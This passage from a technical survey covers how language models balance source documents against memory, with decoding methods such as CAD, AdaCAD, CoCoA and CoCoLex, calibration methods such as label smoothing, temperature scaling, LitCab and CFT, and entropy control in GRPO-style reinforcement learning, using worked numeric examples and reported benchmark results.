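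The usual test is NQ-Swap, a set of questions with passages in which another name of the same type replaces the true answer, so a model that follows the passage gives the replacement. With a weight of 1, CAD raised the 30-billion-parameter LLaMA's score from 9.6% to 37.7%. For summaries, Shi and colleagues used a weight of 0.5, which raised the same model's factual-consistency score on news articles from 76.8 to 87.8.

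Newer models need less help to follow a source text. *Two Views, Two Strengths* (Lee, Park and Lim, 2026) tested six instruction-tuned models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. With ordinary sampling, they averaged 56.9 on NQ-Swap, using a more lenient score that gives credit for partly matching answers.

### Why a fixed weight overcorrects

One passage that Lee and colleagues used contains the cast entry "Rashida Jones as Zooey Rice". Asked who plays Zoey in the film *I Love You, Man*, Llama 3.1 8B normally outputs the correct answer, but with CAD it outputs "Zooey Rice". The contrast favors tokens that are unlikely without the passage, so it doesn't favor a correct answer that was already likely without it.

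Suppose each name is a single token. The right answer, "Rashida Jones", has a logit of 3.0 with or without the passage, while "Zooey Rice" has a logit of 1.0 with it and −2.0 without it. At a weight of 1, the combined logits are 3.0 for "Rashida Jones" and 4.0 for "Zooey Rice", so the probability of the right answer drops from 88% to 27%.

At a weight of 1, CAD overturns the favourite whenever the document cuts its lead by more than half. The lead fell from 5.0 to 2.0 here and from 1.5 to 0.2 in the first example, so CAD overturns the favourite in both. The formula does not distinguish an outdated memory from a correct answer that the document also supports.

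### Setting the weight token by token

In *Discerning and Resolving Knowledge Conflicts through Adaptive Decoding with Contextual Information-Entropy Constraint*, Yuan, Yang and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to limit the contrast. They borrowed the stable entropy zone and reasoned that a document that agrees with the model's memory should resemble text the model could have written. Their method compares each candidate's surprisal given the document with the model's entropy without it. Candidates outside a band count as conflicting and get CAD's contrast. At the default weight of 1, candidates inside the band keep their ordinary scores.

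In the published formulas, however, the entropy cancels out. They subtract the same entropy from every candidate's surprisal and then apply a softmax, whose output doesn't change when the same constant is subtracted from every input. The resulting rule resembles min-p. It applies the contrast to candidates with more than a quarter of the top candidate's probability, if there are at least two, and to some of the least likely tokens in the vocabulary. In effect, the method intervenes when the model still gives substantial probability to more than one answer after reading the document. That would fix the first example and, with a full vocabulary, leave the Rashida Jones example unchanged.

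With Llama 2 13B on real questions where the document agreed with the model's memory, ordinary decoding scored 73.1%, CAD 67.5% and the entropy constraint 72.4%. Where they conflicted, the scores were 38.5%, 40.5% and 39.9%. The constraint avoided most of CAD's loss when the two agreed and kept about two-thirds of its small gain when they conflicted.

*AdaCAD* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2024) sets the weight to the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two distributions, which is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they have no tokens in common. In the film example the divergence is about 0.05, so the model keeps the correct answer. But in the first example it is only 0.06, well below the 0.15 needed, and the model still gives the answer from memory. A small divergence can mean that the document agrees with the model's memory, or that it contradicts that memory but hasn't changed the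 model's predictions enough. For long texts, Wang and colleagues set a minimum weight of 0.3, because the opening words tend to be generic and the divergence starts low.

Khandelwal, Gupta and Agrawal (2025), in *CoCoA*, combined three signals: a divergence that is more sensitive to unlikely tokens, the drop in entropy when the model sees the document, and the gap between the two most likely tokens. The idea is to lean on the document when it conflicts with memory and leaves the model with a clear preference. They compared the methods on 500 questions with Llama 3 70B:

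| Decoding rule | Document contradicts memory | Document agrees with memory |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 51.6% | 88.2% |
| CAD | 79.6% | 64.0% |
| Entropy constraint | 50.8% | 83.6% |
| AdaCAD | 62.8% | 86.4% |
| CoCoA | 80.8% | 86.6% |

CoCoA's published formula can't explain why it scores so much better than the other methods here. The formula takes a weighted average of the log probabilities with and without the document, using weights between 0 and 1. An answer that is most probable both with and without the document therefore stays most probable at every weight, and full weight on the document is the same as ordinary decoding. Yet in an ablation with Llama 3 8B, fixed equal weights scored 62.5% on NQ-Swap, while ordinary greedy decoding scored 47.8%. Giving half the weight to the model's memory shouldn't make it follow the document more often. The code behind the results probably does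 something different from the formula.

Baseline results also vary between papers. With Llama 2 13B, a weight of 1 and swapped answers, CAD gained 25 points over greedy decoding in tests by Wang and colleagues, but 7 points in tests by Yuan and colleagues. It gained almost nothing (49.02% to 49.07%) in *Dynamic Attention-Guided Context Decoding for Mitigating Context Faithfulness Hallucinations* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). Differences in prompts or code seem to matter as much as the choice of method.

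In the most recent comparison, Lee and colleagues averaged results over six models. CAD gained 7.8 points on passages that contradict the facts but lost 2.1 on ordinary ones. AdaCAD gained 3.2 points on the contradicting passages and 0.1 on the ordinary ones, so adapting the weight avoided the loss but gave up more than half of CAD's gain.

Lee and colleagues' own method keeps the weights fixed and changes the prompts being compared. CAD's second prompt removes both the passage and the instruction to use it. Lee and colleagues separate these changes with two prompts, one that tells the model to ignore the passage and one that contains a passage from a different question. They contrast the original prompt with both, at weights of 1.0 and 0.5. This gained 7.2 points on contradicting passages and 0.8 on ordinary ones, with about three times the compute of normal sampling. Much of CAD's overcorrection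 can therefore be avoided without measuring confidence. A stricter instruction, to follow the passage even against the model's own knowledge, raised ordinary sampling's score on NQ-Swap by 3.4 points without a second run.

### Attention-guided decoding

Huang and colleagues wanted a method that runs the model only once, so they looked for signs of error in a single next-token distribution. They took 3,000 questions that Llama 2 7B had answered correctly and 3,000 that it had answered wrongly, all with supporting documents, and measured entropy at the first token of each answer. They normalised the entropy to between 0 and 1 by dividing it by its maximum, the logarithm of the vocabulary size. The average was 0.36 for wrong answers and 0.29 for correct ones, or about 3.7 and 3.0 nats with Llama 2's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. The two groups overlapped heavily, so no cut-off would separate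 them well.

In 66% of the wrong answers, the right token was still among the ten most likely tokens, so a decoder might only need to move it up a few places.

To find out which tokens to push, the method uses attention, the mechanism by which a transformer weighs earlier tokens when it predicts the next one. Huang and colleagues trained a simple classifier on 100 examples to recognise, from attention patterns, which document tokens the model is drawing on. At each step, the decoder converts the attention on those tokens into a distribution U, keeps only tokens that are already in the model's top ten, and computes

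new score = P + α × normalised entropy × U

where P is the model's probability for the token. The scaling factor α is 2 for base models and 4 for chat models.

Suppose U is 0.5 for the source's answer in a base model. At a normalised entropy of 0.36, that answer gains 2 × 0.36 × 0.5 = 0.36, which is often large enough for the model to choose it. If the model gives 95% probability to the answer from memory and 5% to the source's, normalised entropy is about 0.02 and the gain is only 0.02, so the method leaves confident mistakes uncorrected by design.

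The reported relative improvements over greedy decoding are 17.67% for base models and 2.25% for chat models, or about 8.2 and 1.3 percentage points. Huang and colleagues attribute the smaller gain to instruction tuning, which leaves a model with less uncertainty for their method to use. Since most people use tuned models, the smaller figure is more relevant.

### CoCoLex: copying when unsure

Legal writing reuses exact phrases, because a small change in wording can alter the meaning. Santosh, Elkhayat and colleagues (2025), in *CoCoLex*, therefore let the model copy from its source when it is unsure:

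1. As the model reads the document, store its hidden state (the network's internal vector) at each position, together with the token that comes next.
2. At each step of writing, find the stored states closest to the current one. The tokens that followed them form a copying distribution, in which closer matches count for more.
3. Compute the normalised entropy of the model's own distribution and set its confidence to exp(−normalised entropy).
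4. Smooth this value by averaging it with the previous step's, and keep it between 0.2 and 0.8.
5. Use the result as the model's share of the final distribution, and give the rest to copying.

For example, a normalised entropy of 0.36 gives a confidence of 0.70. If the previous value was 0.80, the smoothed share is 0.75, and copying supplies the remaining 0.25.

The gate is insensitive to some differences in entropy. Normalised entropy can't exceed 1, so the model's share never falls below about 0.37 and the lower limit of 0.2 never applies. The upper limit of 0.8 applies whenever normalised entropy is below 0.22, which is about 2.3 nats for a vocabulary of 32,000. Steady entropies of 0.1 and 2 nats therefore produce the same 80–20 mix.

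Santosh and colleagues tested the method on five legal datasets. The table shows an automatic score of how well the source supported Mistral 7B's answers on two of them. Answers about contracts averaged 31 words, and passages of US case-law analysis averaged 188.

| Method | Contracts | Case law |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | 76.3 | 74.0 |
| AdaCAD | 79.6 | 66.5 |
| Copying with a fixed share of 0.5 | 80.7 | 78.6 |
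| CoCoLex | 81.0 | 79.5 |

AdaCAD and CAD both helped with short answers and hurt long ones. Nearly all of CoCoLex's advantage came from copying, since the confidence signal added less than a point on either dataset. Even that gain may overstate the signal's effect. CoCoLex can give the model a share of up to 0.8, so a fixed share of 0.8 would have been a better test of whether the signal matters.

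Copying text tends to raise a score for agreement with the source, but correctness against reference answers also improved, from 42.4 to 58.1 on case law. A legal expert who rated 25 answers per method gave CoCoLex 4.44 out of 5 for faithfulness, compared with 4.24 for ordinary decoding and 3.84 for AdaCAD. However, every method ran with a strong penalty on repeated tokens. If the penalty also counted words in the prompt, as it does by default in widely used software, it would have discouraged the other methods from quoting the source.

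### Confident errors and false documents

Attention-guided decoding and CoCoLex both assume that a model is unsure when it departs from its source, but the evidence for this is thin. Across six models, Huang and colleagues found correlations between entropy and answer quality of −0.22 to −0.53 when the model had the document and −0.23 to −0.43 when it had none. Entropy therefore predicts errors even when there is no source to depart from. Huang and colleagues also counted every wrong answer as unfaithful, although a model can get an answer wrong by misreading the document rather than ignoring it.

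A model can also confidently ignore its source. One of the passages from Lee and colleagues names Paige O'Hara as the actor who played Captain Phasma in *Star Wars*. With ordinary sampling, Llama 3.1 8B did not give that name in any of three runs, and the printed answer is the real actor, Gwendoline Christie. This example is hand-picked, and how often models confidently override a source is still an open question. CAD is better suited to such cases than an entropy trigger because it responds to how much the document changed the model's predictions, even when the model remains confident.

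After CAD applies its contrast, the adjusted probability no longer measures the model's internal confidence. In the first example, the chosen weight raised the probability of the source's answer from 45% to 75% without any new evidence.

None of these methods checks whether the document is true. In FaithEval, one of the tests that Lee and colleagues used, each passage supports a multiple-choice option that is false in reality. CAD raised the share of answers that followed the passage from 63.6% to 73.7%, so the model was wrong more often. Measuring entropy doesn't solve this problem, because a clearly written false passage can make a model as certain as a true one. CoCoA would give the passage more weight because of that certainty. Lee and colleagues advise checking passages from uncontrolled sources before using their method.

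Yuan and colleagues compared decoding methods on documents retrieved by a search system, using questions that the model couldn't answer from memory. With the top search result as the source, ordinary decoding answered 16.8% of the questions correctly, CAD 16.2% and the entropy constraint 16.8%. When an ideal filter removed the irrelevant results, the scores rose to 34.9%, 34.1% and 35.8%. The filter raised accuracy by about 18 points, while the best decoding rule added less than one.

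## Penalties and rescaling that correct confidence in supervised training

Decoding rules don't change the network, so a model that assigns a high probability to a wrong answer still does. Developers can change these probabilities by adding a term to the training loss or by rescaling the logits after training. Most of these methods are meant to restore calibration that the model lost after pretraining.

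### How pretraining produces calibration

Nakkiran and colleagues attribute this calibration to the training loss, because a miscalibrated model could easily lower its loss by adjusting its confidence. The model in the earlier example had 70% confidence and 60% accuracy. Multiplying the probability of every wording of its top answer by 0.64, then rescaling all the probabilities to sum to 1, would lower its average loss by about 0.02 nats per question.

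They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated on meaning exactly when no adjustment of this kind lowers its loss. The rest of the argument is less secure because they assume that pretraining finds every adjustment that is easy to learn. This adjustment must also be easy to learn, but they prove only that a small addition to the network could carry it out if the model can predict its own answers.

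That condition matters because the model writes one token at a time. An answer that opens with "The" could still name either Paris or Lyon. To lower the total probability of Paris by the right amount, the model has to adjust the probability of "The" according to how often that opening leads to Paris.

The theory predicts calibration only for base models that answer directly. Tuning on rewards or preferences doesn't minimise surprisal, and a model that reasons first can't predict which answer its reasoning will reach.

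Nakkiran and colleagues tested this in more than 650 evaluations of models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using two sets of maths problems and two of factual questions. They sampled 50 responses per question. Nearly all base models that answered in a phrase or a sentence were well calibrated, whatever their size. Many tuned chat models were not, and most of those were overconfident.

Mistral 7B stayed fairly well calibrated after supervised fine-tuning on example conversations, but became clearly overconfident after direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour the preferred response in each of many pairs. Base models that reasoned before answering were underconfident. On school maths, their most common answer across 50 samples was almost always right, but enough samples gave other answers to make the confidence too low.

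A further test of the theory doesn't need correct answers. The researchers trained a small add-on for Qwen2.5 models to produce the same spread of answers as the full model, directly from the question. Calibration was also poor where the add-on did this badly, which was mostly in cases where the model normally reasons before answering. This fits the theory, but there are only 15 comparisons, all on one set of school maths problems.

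The theory covers only questions that resemble the training data, which may explain why supervised fine-tuning can worsen calibration even though it minimises surprisal. Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025), in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, found that instruction tuning made open models overconfident on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) reports the same for every language tested, including those unlikely to appear in the tuning data. Instruction data look little like exam questions, so a model can fit the instruction data well and still be miscalibrated on the exam.

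### Label smoothing and the entropy penalty

Ordinary supervised training minimises −ln p(reference), the surprisal of the token in the training text. This loss keeps falling as the probability approaches 1, so training pushes a model that fits its data well towards complete certainty. Label smoothing stops the push earlier by taking a share β from the reference token and spreading it evenly over all K tokens:

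loss = −Σₖ tₖ ln pₖ, where tₖ = (1 − β) + β/K for the reference token and β/K for every other

With four tokens and β = 0.1, the target probability is 0.925 for the reference token and 0.025 for each of the others. The loss is lowest when the reference token leads by ln(0.925 / 0.025) = 3.61 logits, and a larger lead increases the loss. The top token in the first section's four-token example leads by 4.57 logits, so smoothing would lower its probability from 0.97 to 0.925.

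*Towards Objective Fine-tuning* (2025) gives an equivalent form, which is the ordinary loss plus β/(1 − β) times the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the uniform distribution to the model's. The added term does not depend on whether the model's most probable answer is right. Suppose a calibrated model has a confidence of 0.9 on a group of four-option questions, and β = 0.1. A perfect fit to the smoothed targets lowers its confidence to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.025 = 0.835 for right and wrong answers alike, although nine in ten are still right. Smoothing therefore makes a calibrated model underconfident, and it helps an overconfident one only if the reduction is about the right size.

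Google's Gemma 2 has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, so with β = 0.1 the reference token keeps a probability of 0.9 and each other token gets about 1 in 2.6 million. A model that reproduced this target exactly would draw a random vocabulary entry about once every ten steps unless the decoder truncated the distribution. Multiple-choice tests don't detect this because they compare only the probabilities of the answer letters.

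The entropy penalty, also called the confidence penalty, rewards entropy directly:

loss = −ln p(reference) − λH

*LITCAB* (Liu, Khalifa and Wang, 2023) credits the entropy penalty to Gabriel Pereyra and colleagues, who proposed it in 2017. It restrains extreme confidence much less than label smoothing does. If the reference is always the same one of four tokens, the loss is lowest when that token's probability multiplied by its logit's lead over the others equals 1/λ. At λ = 0.1, the lead is about 10 and the probability is 0.9999, compared with 0.925 for label smoothing at β = 0.1. This is because label smoothing's penalty grows without limit as any token's probability approaches zero, while entropy can't fall below zero. Like label smoothing, the entropy penalty applies equally to right and wrong answers.

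### Better calibration, worse selection

Huang, Lu and Zeng fine-tuned three models on three instruction datasets, with β = 0.1 and without smoothing. ECE fell in every comparison, and accuracy barely moved. On MMLU, after training on a dataset named Tulu 3, the results were:

| Model | ECE without smoothing | ECE with smoothing | Accuracy without | Accuracy with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.096 | 0.028 | 60.0% | 60.3% |
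| Llama 3 8B | 0.050 | 0.012 | 65.1% | 64.6% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.341 | 0.020 | 53.3% | 53.1% |

(In one part of the published table, Gemma's results on another test are identical to Mistral's in all six numbers, which is probably a copying error.)

Smoothing helped the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model much less than the 8-billion one, and helped the 1-billion one even less. Huang, Lu and Zeng explain this with a lower bound on entropy. A network with short internal vectors and a large vocabulary can't make its logits differ enough to become very confident, so smoothing has little overconfidence to remove. Gemma 2 2B doesn't fit this explanation, because it is small and has the largest vocabulary but improved the most. They attribute the exception to a cap that Gemma 2 places on its logits, which they say lowers the entropy bound. But a cap makes the largest logits smaller, which raises the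 bound according to their formula.

Lower ECE doesn't make a model better at knowing when to abstain. In selective answering, a system answers only when its confidence exceeds a threshold and passes the other questions to a person. This depends on whether right answers rank above wrong ones, and Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, show that smoothing makes the ranking worse. Compared with ordinary training, it pushes the top logit down by

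β × (probability that the prediction is right − 1/K)

With four options and β = 0.1, the push is 0.075 downwards for a prediction that is certain to be right and 0.025 upwards for one that is certain to be wrong. Among predictions that start with the same confidence, smoothing therefore lowers confidence more for those that are more likely to be right. In the perfect fit described above, confidence depends only on the true probability, so smoothing doesn't change how predictions rank by confidence. It harms the ranking where the model fits its data unevenly.

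Most of the evidence comes from image classifiers. Xia and colleagues trained networks on photographs, tested them on a mixture of photographs and sketches, and accepted the most confident tenth of the predictions. Of 9,088 accepted predictions, 168 were wrong without smoothing, 470 with β = 0.1 and 905 with β = 0.3. Dividing the logits by a measure of their overall size and using the largest result as the confidence score recovered much of the loss on photographs. It did almost nothing for networks trained without smoothing.

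There is little evidence about how well these methods work for language models. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B with label smoothing on small datasets for eight tasks. Averaged over the tasks, accuracy on the more confident half of the answers was 0.319, compared with 0.459 for a method that kept the original model's answers. They suspect that the model overfit the small training sets. They didn't compare against a model fine-tuned without smoothing, so we can't tell how much of the lower accuracy was due to smoothing.

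### Losses that depend on correctness

A more selective penalty would raise uncertainty only where the model is wrong. Krishnan, Khanna and Tickoo (2024), in *Enhancing Trust in Large Language Models via Uncertainty-Calibrated Fine-Tuning*, divide the training positions into those where the model's favourite token matches the reference and those where it doesn't. With P for the favourite's probability and H for the entropy, each position costs

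- −(1 − P) × ln(1 − tanh H) if the favourite is right
- −P × ln(tanh H) if it is wrong

Tanh maps entropy to the range from 0 to 1. The total loss is the average loss over correct positions plus the average loss over incorrect ones. If the model gives one option a probability of 0.97 and three others 0.01 each, the loss is 0.005 when the most likely option is right and 1.74 when it is wrong. If all four options are equally likely, the loss is 1.61 when the prediction is right and 0.03 when it is wrong, so training penalises needless doubt as well as false certainty.

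The method improved the detection of wrong answers on CoQA, a set of questions about supplied passages. With Llama 2 7B, the AUROC of semantic entropy was 0.747 before fine-tuning, 0.689 after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.774 after fine-tuning with the new loss. On TriviaQA, the gain over ordinary fine-tuning was much smaller, from 0.837 to 0.842.

When the model's most likely token is wrong, this loss flattens the distribution but doesn't favour the reference token over any other alternative. It also treats a valid synonym as an error, because it compares single tokens. *Functional-level Uncertainty Quantification for Calibrated Fine-tuning on LLMs* (2024) proposes another loss of this type, which cut ECE by more than 25% without reducing accuracy. That loss also requires knowing during training whether an answer is correct. This is simple for multiple-choice questions, but for open answers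 the researchers had to use word overlap with a reference instead.

### One temperature, many temperatures and learned biases

The correction that needs the least compute leaves the trained network unchanged and fits a temperature on questions with known answers. Dividing the logits by this temperature keeps their order, so greedy decoding produces the same text, and accuracy on multiple-choice questions can't change.

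Rescaling does change sampled text. An overconfident model needs a temperature above 1, and at T = 2 the chance of drawing a token other than the most likely one in the four-token example rises from 3% to 23%. A developer can avoid this side effect by generating text from the original distribution and using the rescaled one only to report confidence. Mattei and Loureiro note that people usually set the temperature by hand, without calibration data, to make text more or less varied. There is no particular reason to expect a temperature chosen for variety to make confidence accurate.

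Liu and colleagues also say that rescaling can't change how different outputs rank by confidence. That is true of the options at a single step, but not of answers to different questions. Suppose the top option's logit is 2 above that of its only alternative in one question, and 3.2 above that of each of three alternatives in another. The confidences are 0.88 and 0.89 at T = 1, but 0.73 and 0.62 at T = 2. Rescaling with a single temperature can therefore change which questions a selective system answers.

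A single temperature also has to suit every token, although most tokens in a response are routine words and only a few carry the answer. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, added one transformer layer that takes the model's last hidden state and predicts a temperature for each token. This still can't change how the model ranks the candidate tokens at each step. Training minimises the surprisal of the reference token when the model's most probable token matches it, and otherwise pushes the distribution towards uniform.

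They trained the layer on general instruction data and tested it on other tasks. For the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, ECE on MMLU was 0.298 without correction, 0.270 with a single temperature and 0.125 with adaptive temperatures. Part of this gain came from the mixed loss, since training with ordinary surprisal or label smoothing instead gave an ECE of 0.149 at best. The gains were less consistent elsewhere. On TriviaQA, adaptive temperatures gave the 13-billion-parameter model a slightly lower ECE than a single temperature did (0.061 versus 0.065), but a worse Brier score (0.200 versus 0.185).

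Adaptive temperatures also failed in a recent application. In speculative decoding, a small draft model proposes tokens and a large model accepts or rejects them, so the draft's distribution should match the large model's. *Draft Calibration for Speculative Decoding* (2026) reports that ideal temperatures for each token would bring a larger gain than replacing T = 1 with one fitted temperature per task. But the layers trained to predict them did no better than a single temperature, and some did slightly worse. The result shows that the right temperature for a token can be hard to predict, although matching a larger model is a different goal from matching confidence to accuracy.

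LitCab, the method from Liu and colleagues, changes individual logits instead. It adds Wh + b to them, where h is the last hidden state and W and b are learned. This single linear layer adds less than 2% to the model's parameters. Unlike a temperature, it can change which token ranks first. For each question, Liu and colleagues collected a right answer and three wrong ones, and for each wrong one they minimised

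max(0, 1 + confidence in the wrong answer − confidence in the right answer)

Confidence lies between 0 and 1, so the second term is never negative and the max has no effect. The loss pushes confidence towards 1 for right answers and towards 0 for wrong ones. It isn't a proper scoring rule, and it doesn't make 70% confidence correspond to 70% accuracy.

LitCab lowered the average ECE of Llama 2 7B over eight tasks from 0.137 to 0.093, while rescaling with a single temperature raised it to 0.145. More than half of LitCab's gain came from one task, answering questions that have several answers, where ECE fell from 0.290 to 0.096. In generated biographies, which Liu and colleagues scored claim by claim, ECE hardly changed (0.169 to 0.166).

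### Restoring calibration after preference training

Suppose 70% of people prefer one response to another. A calibrated model would give that response 70% of the pair's probability, but preference training pushes the share well above this. Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, argue that the habit carries over to exams, where the model puts nearly all its probability on one option whether or not it is right. (Reinforcement learning can also cause overconfidence by collapsing entropy.)

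Their theory sets a threshold at the highest accuracy a model can have with zero ECE. A model below the threshold is in the calibratable regime and can reach zero ECE without losing accuracy. A model above it is in the non-calibratable regime, where some calibration error must remain. In both regimes, they bound ECE by twice the distance between the model's accuracy and the threshold. If the threshold is 60%, for example, a model with 50% accuracy should have an ECE of at most 0.20. An ECE above the bound means the model is poorly trained and fine-tuning can easily improve it.

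Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows where the threshold lies for a real model. The second regime is probably a description of what fine-tuning reaches in practice rather than a hard limit. Replacing every confidence with the model's overall accuracy gives zero confidence ECE without changing any answers, as the invented table in the first section showed. Two of their theorems assume a model that can represent any distribution, and such a model could always make this replacement.

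They propose one training method for each regime:

1. **Calibration-aware fine-tuning (CFT)** trains on multiple-choice questions and minimises the surprisal of the correct letter. Despite the name, the reported version has no calibration term, because adding one made little difference.
2. **Regularised CFT (RCFT)** also trains the model to predict the words of the question, which raises accuracy further. To limit the resulting miscalibration, it sorts questions into bins by confidence, measures the accuracy in each bin, and penalises the squared difference between the model's confidence and that accuracy. It repeats this as training proceeds.

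Xiao and colleagues trained on 3,000 questions from three exams and tested on 2,000 others from the same exams, then on ARC-Challenge, a science exam that they hadn't used in training. These are averages over their four models, which have 7 or 8 billion parameters:

| Method | ECE, same exams | Accuracy, same exams | ECE, new exam | Accuracy, new exam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference-trained model | 0.174 | 57.8% | 0.118 | 68.1% |
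| One temperature | 0.080 | 57.8% | 0.076 | 68.1% |
| Label smoothing | 0.150 | 60.4% | 0.086 | 65.8% |
| CFT | 0.045 | 60.0% | 0.042 | 72.8% |
| RCFT | 0.083 | 77.9% | 0.075 | 72.2% |

CFT improved a version of Llama 3.1 8B the most, cutting its ECE from 0.195 to 0.024 and raising its accuracy from 62.3% to 64.1%. RCFT brought the same model to 83.4% accuracy with an ECE of 0.090. RCFT's larger accuracy gain was limited to the training exams, since it did no better than CFT on the new exam.

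CFT's advantage over a single temperature depends on the measure. The ECE in the table covers only the option the model chose. Classwise ECE, a stricter version, covers the probabilities of all four options. By that measure, a single temperature did better than CFT on the training exams for all four models, averaging 0.039 against CFT's 0.067.

CFT's success fits the theory from Nakkiran and colleagues. Minimising surprisal on general instructions had damaged calibration on exam questions, and minimising it on exam questions restored that calibration. The fine-tuned models also kept most of their quality as chat assistants. In direct comparisons with the originals, a language-model judge preferred the CFT versions 46% to 62% of the time. However, all the calibration tests used multiple-choice questions, and Xiao and colleagues leave free-form text to future work.

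### Raising unlikely truths and lowering confident errors

Supervised training also determines how varied a model's outputs are when reinforcement learning begins. In *Offline Exploration-Aware Fine-Tuning for Long-Chain Mathematical Reasoning*, Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) try to preserve that variety by choosing training examples according to the model's confidence. They first train as usual on a stronger model's correct solutions to which their own model assigns low probability, which raises that probability. Then they collect wrong solutions to which their model assigns very high probability, and lower it by adding a loss of −ln(1 − p) for each token, where p is the token's probability. This second loss has a weight of only 0.0001 because large weights make training unstable.

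After training on 50,000 solutions of the first kind, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model solved an average of 26.2% of problems across six maths tests, compared with 20.2% after ordinary fine-tuning on the same number of solutions. Training on the solutions to which the model already gave the highest probability resulted in 18.1%. Adding the confident errors didn't improve accuracy at this stage (25.6%), but it gave a 7-billion-parameter model the highest entropy at the start of reinforcement learning. After reinforcement learning, the smaller model scored 29.0% with both the first kind of solution and the confident errors, 28.4% with the first kind alone and 22.7% with ordinary fine-tuning. Adding the errors made no difference to the larger model's final accuracy.

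This method uses confidence to select what the model learns. Mu and colleagues judge it by accuracy and entropy, neither of which measures whether the trained model's confidence matches how often it is correct. The second loss also lowers the probability of every token in a wrong solution, even though many of the solution's steps may be correct.

### Calibrated numbers and faithful text

ECE and accuracy are weak evidence of whether a reader can rely on the text. CoQA supplies a passage with each question, but Krishnan and colleagues measured whether uncertainty could be used to detect wrong answers and did not check whether answers went beyond the passage. Liu and colleagues checked the claims in generated biographies against Wikipedia, but the model hadn't received Wikipedia as a source, so this tested whether the claims were true rather than whether they were faithful to a source.

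Correcting the probabilities can make a model's stated confidence less faithful to its internal confidence. Suppose a model writes "definitely" before an answer with an internal confidence of 0.97, and a fitted temperature lowers this to 0.77. Under greedy decoding, the sentence stays the same. If "definitely" conveys a certainty of 1, the faithfulness measure from Yona and colleagues falls from 0.97 to 0.77 for this answer, although calibration may have improved. To correct the wording too, a developer would have to train the model on what it says about its own certainty.

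Reasoning faithfulness is even harder to judge from these results. In the exams from Xiao and colleagues, the models answered with a single letter, so there was no written reasoning to examine. Mu and colleagues trained on long solutions but checked only the final answers.

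## Keeping entropy within limits during reinforcement learning

Supervised training gives a model reference text to imitate. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, and training makes the ones that score well more likely. When a program checks the answers, as in mathematics or coding, researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Developers widely use it to train reasoning models.

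RLVR depends on the model sometimes writing something better than its usual response. If entropy is close to zero, the model's attempts at a question all look alike, and there is little to learn from comparing them. The methods in this section control entropy to keep the model exploring during training. The papers evaluate these methods mainly by accuracy and rarely measure faithfulness in any of its three senses.

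### Why rewarding success sharpens the distribution

Most of these methods modify group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which works like this:

1. Sample a group of responses to the same question, for example eight.
2. Give each response a reward of 1 if its final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. Compute each response's advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation.
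4. Raise the probability of every token in responses with a positive advantage, and lower it in responses with a negative one.

If two of eight answers are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each right answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the question has no effect on training.

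GRPO usually makes several updates from one batch of responses, so it uses clipping to limit how far each token's probability can move. It divides the token's current probability by its probability at the time of sampling. The token stops contributing to the update once this ratio rises above 1.2 if GRPO is reinforcing it, or falls below 0.8 if GRPO is suppressing it.

Reinforcing right answers can reduce variety even among right answers. Suppose a model has two correct methods for a question. It uses the first 60% of the time and the second 20%, and gets the question wrong in the remaining 20%. On average, an update changes each option's logit in proportion to

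probability × (reward − average reward)

The average reward is 0.8, so with a step size of 1 the changes are +0.12, +0.04 and −0.16. The new probabilities are 0.641, 0.197 and 0.162. The second method loses probability even though it is always right, because the model samples the first method three times as often and so reinforces it more. Entropy over the three options falls from 0.95 to 0.90 nats. Further updates widen the gap between the two methods.

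### The covariance account

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, describe this effect with a covariance. For a small update, entropy changes by

ΔH ≈ −Cov(ln p, Δz)

where p is an option's probability and Δz is the change in its logit. If likely options get the larger increases, the covariance is positive and entropy falls. Reinforcing a rare option has the opposite effect. In the example with two methods, the formula predicts a fall of 0.047 nats, and the actual fall is 0.051.

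Cui and colleagues trained 11 base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on maths and coding problems. The covariance stayed mostly positive, so entropy kept falling. On average, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy came in the first 200 of 2,400 steps. More than 93% of each had occurred by step 800.

They also found that one curve fitted the relationship between accuracy R and entropy H throughout training:

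R = −a exp(H) + b

The constants a and b depend on the model and the data. With invented values of a = 0.1 and b = 0.5, accuracy is 23% at an entropy of 1 nat, 39% at 0.1 nats and 40% at zero. A model that has reached 0.1 nats can gain only one more percentage point. Cui and colleagues conclude that a model trades entropy for reward and that its performance has a predictable ceiling of b − a.

The curve describes runs without entropy control. In those runs, accuracy rises and entropy falls as training goes on, so a simple curve can relate the two even if neither causes the other. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, tested whether accuracy can rise without a fall in entropy by keeping entropy near its starting level. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition with 30 problems, still rose, and ended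 at 34.0% compared with 31.4% without the control.

Low entropy can still stop a model from learning. *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR from a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof that the policy gradient, which determines the model's update, has a size of at most twice the entropy. The gradient therefore approaches zero as entropy does.

### Entropy bonuses, fixed and adaptive

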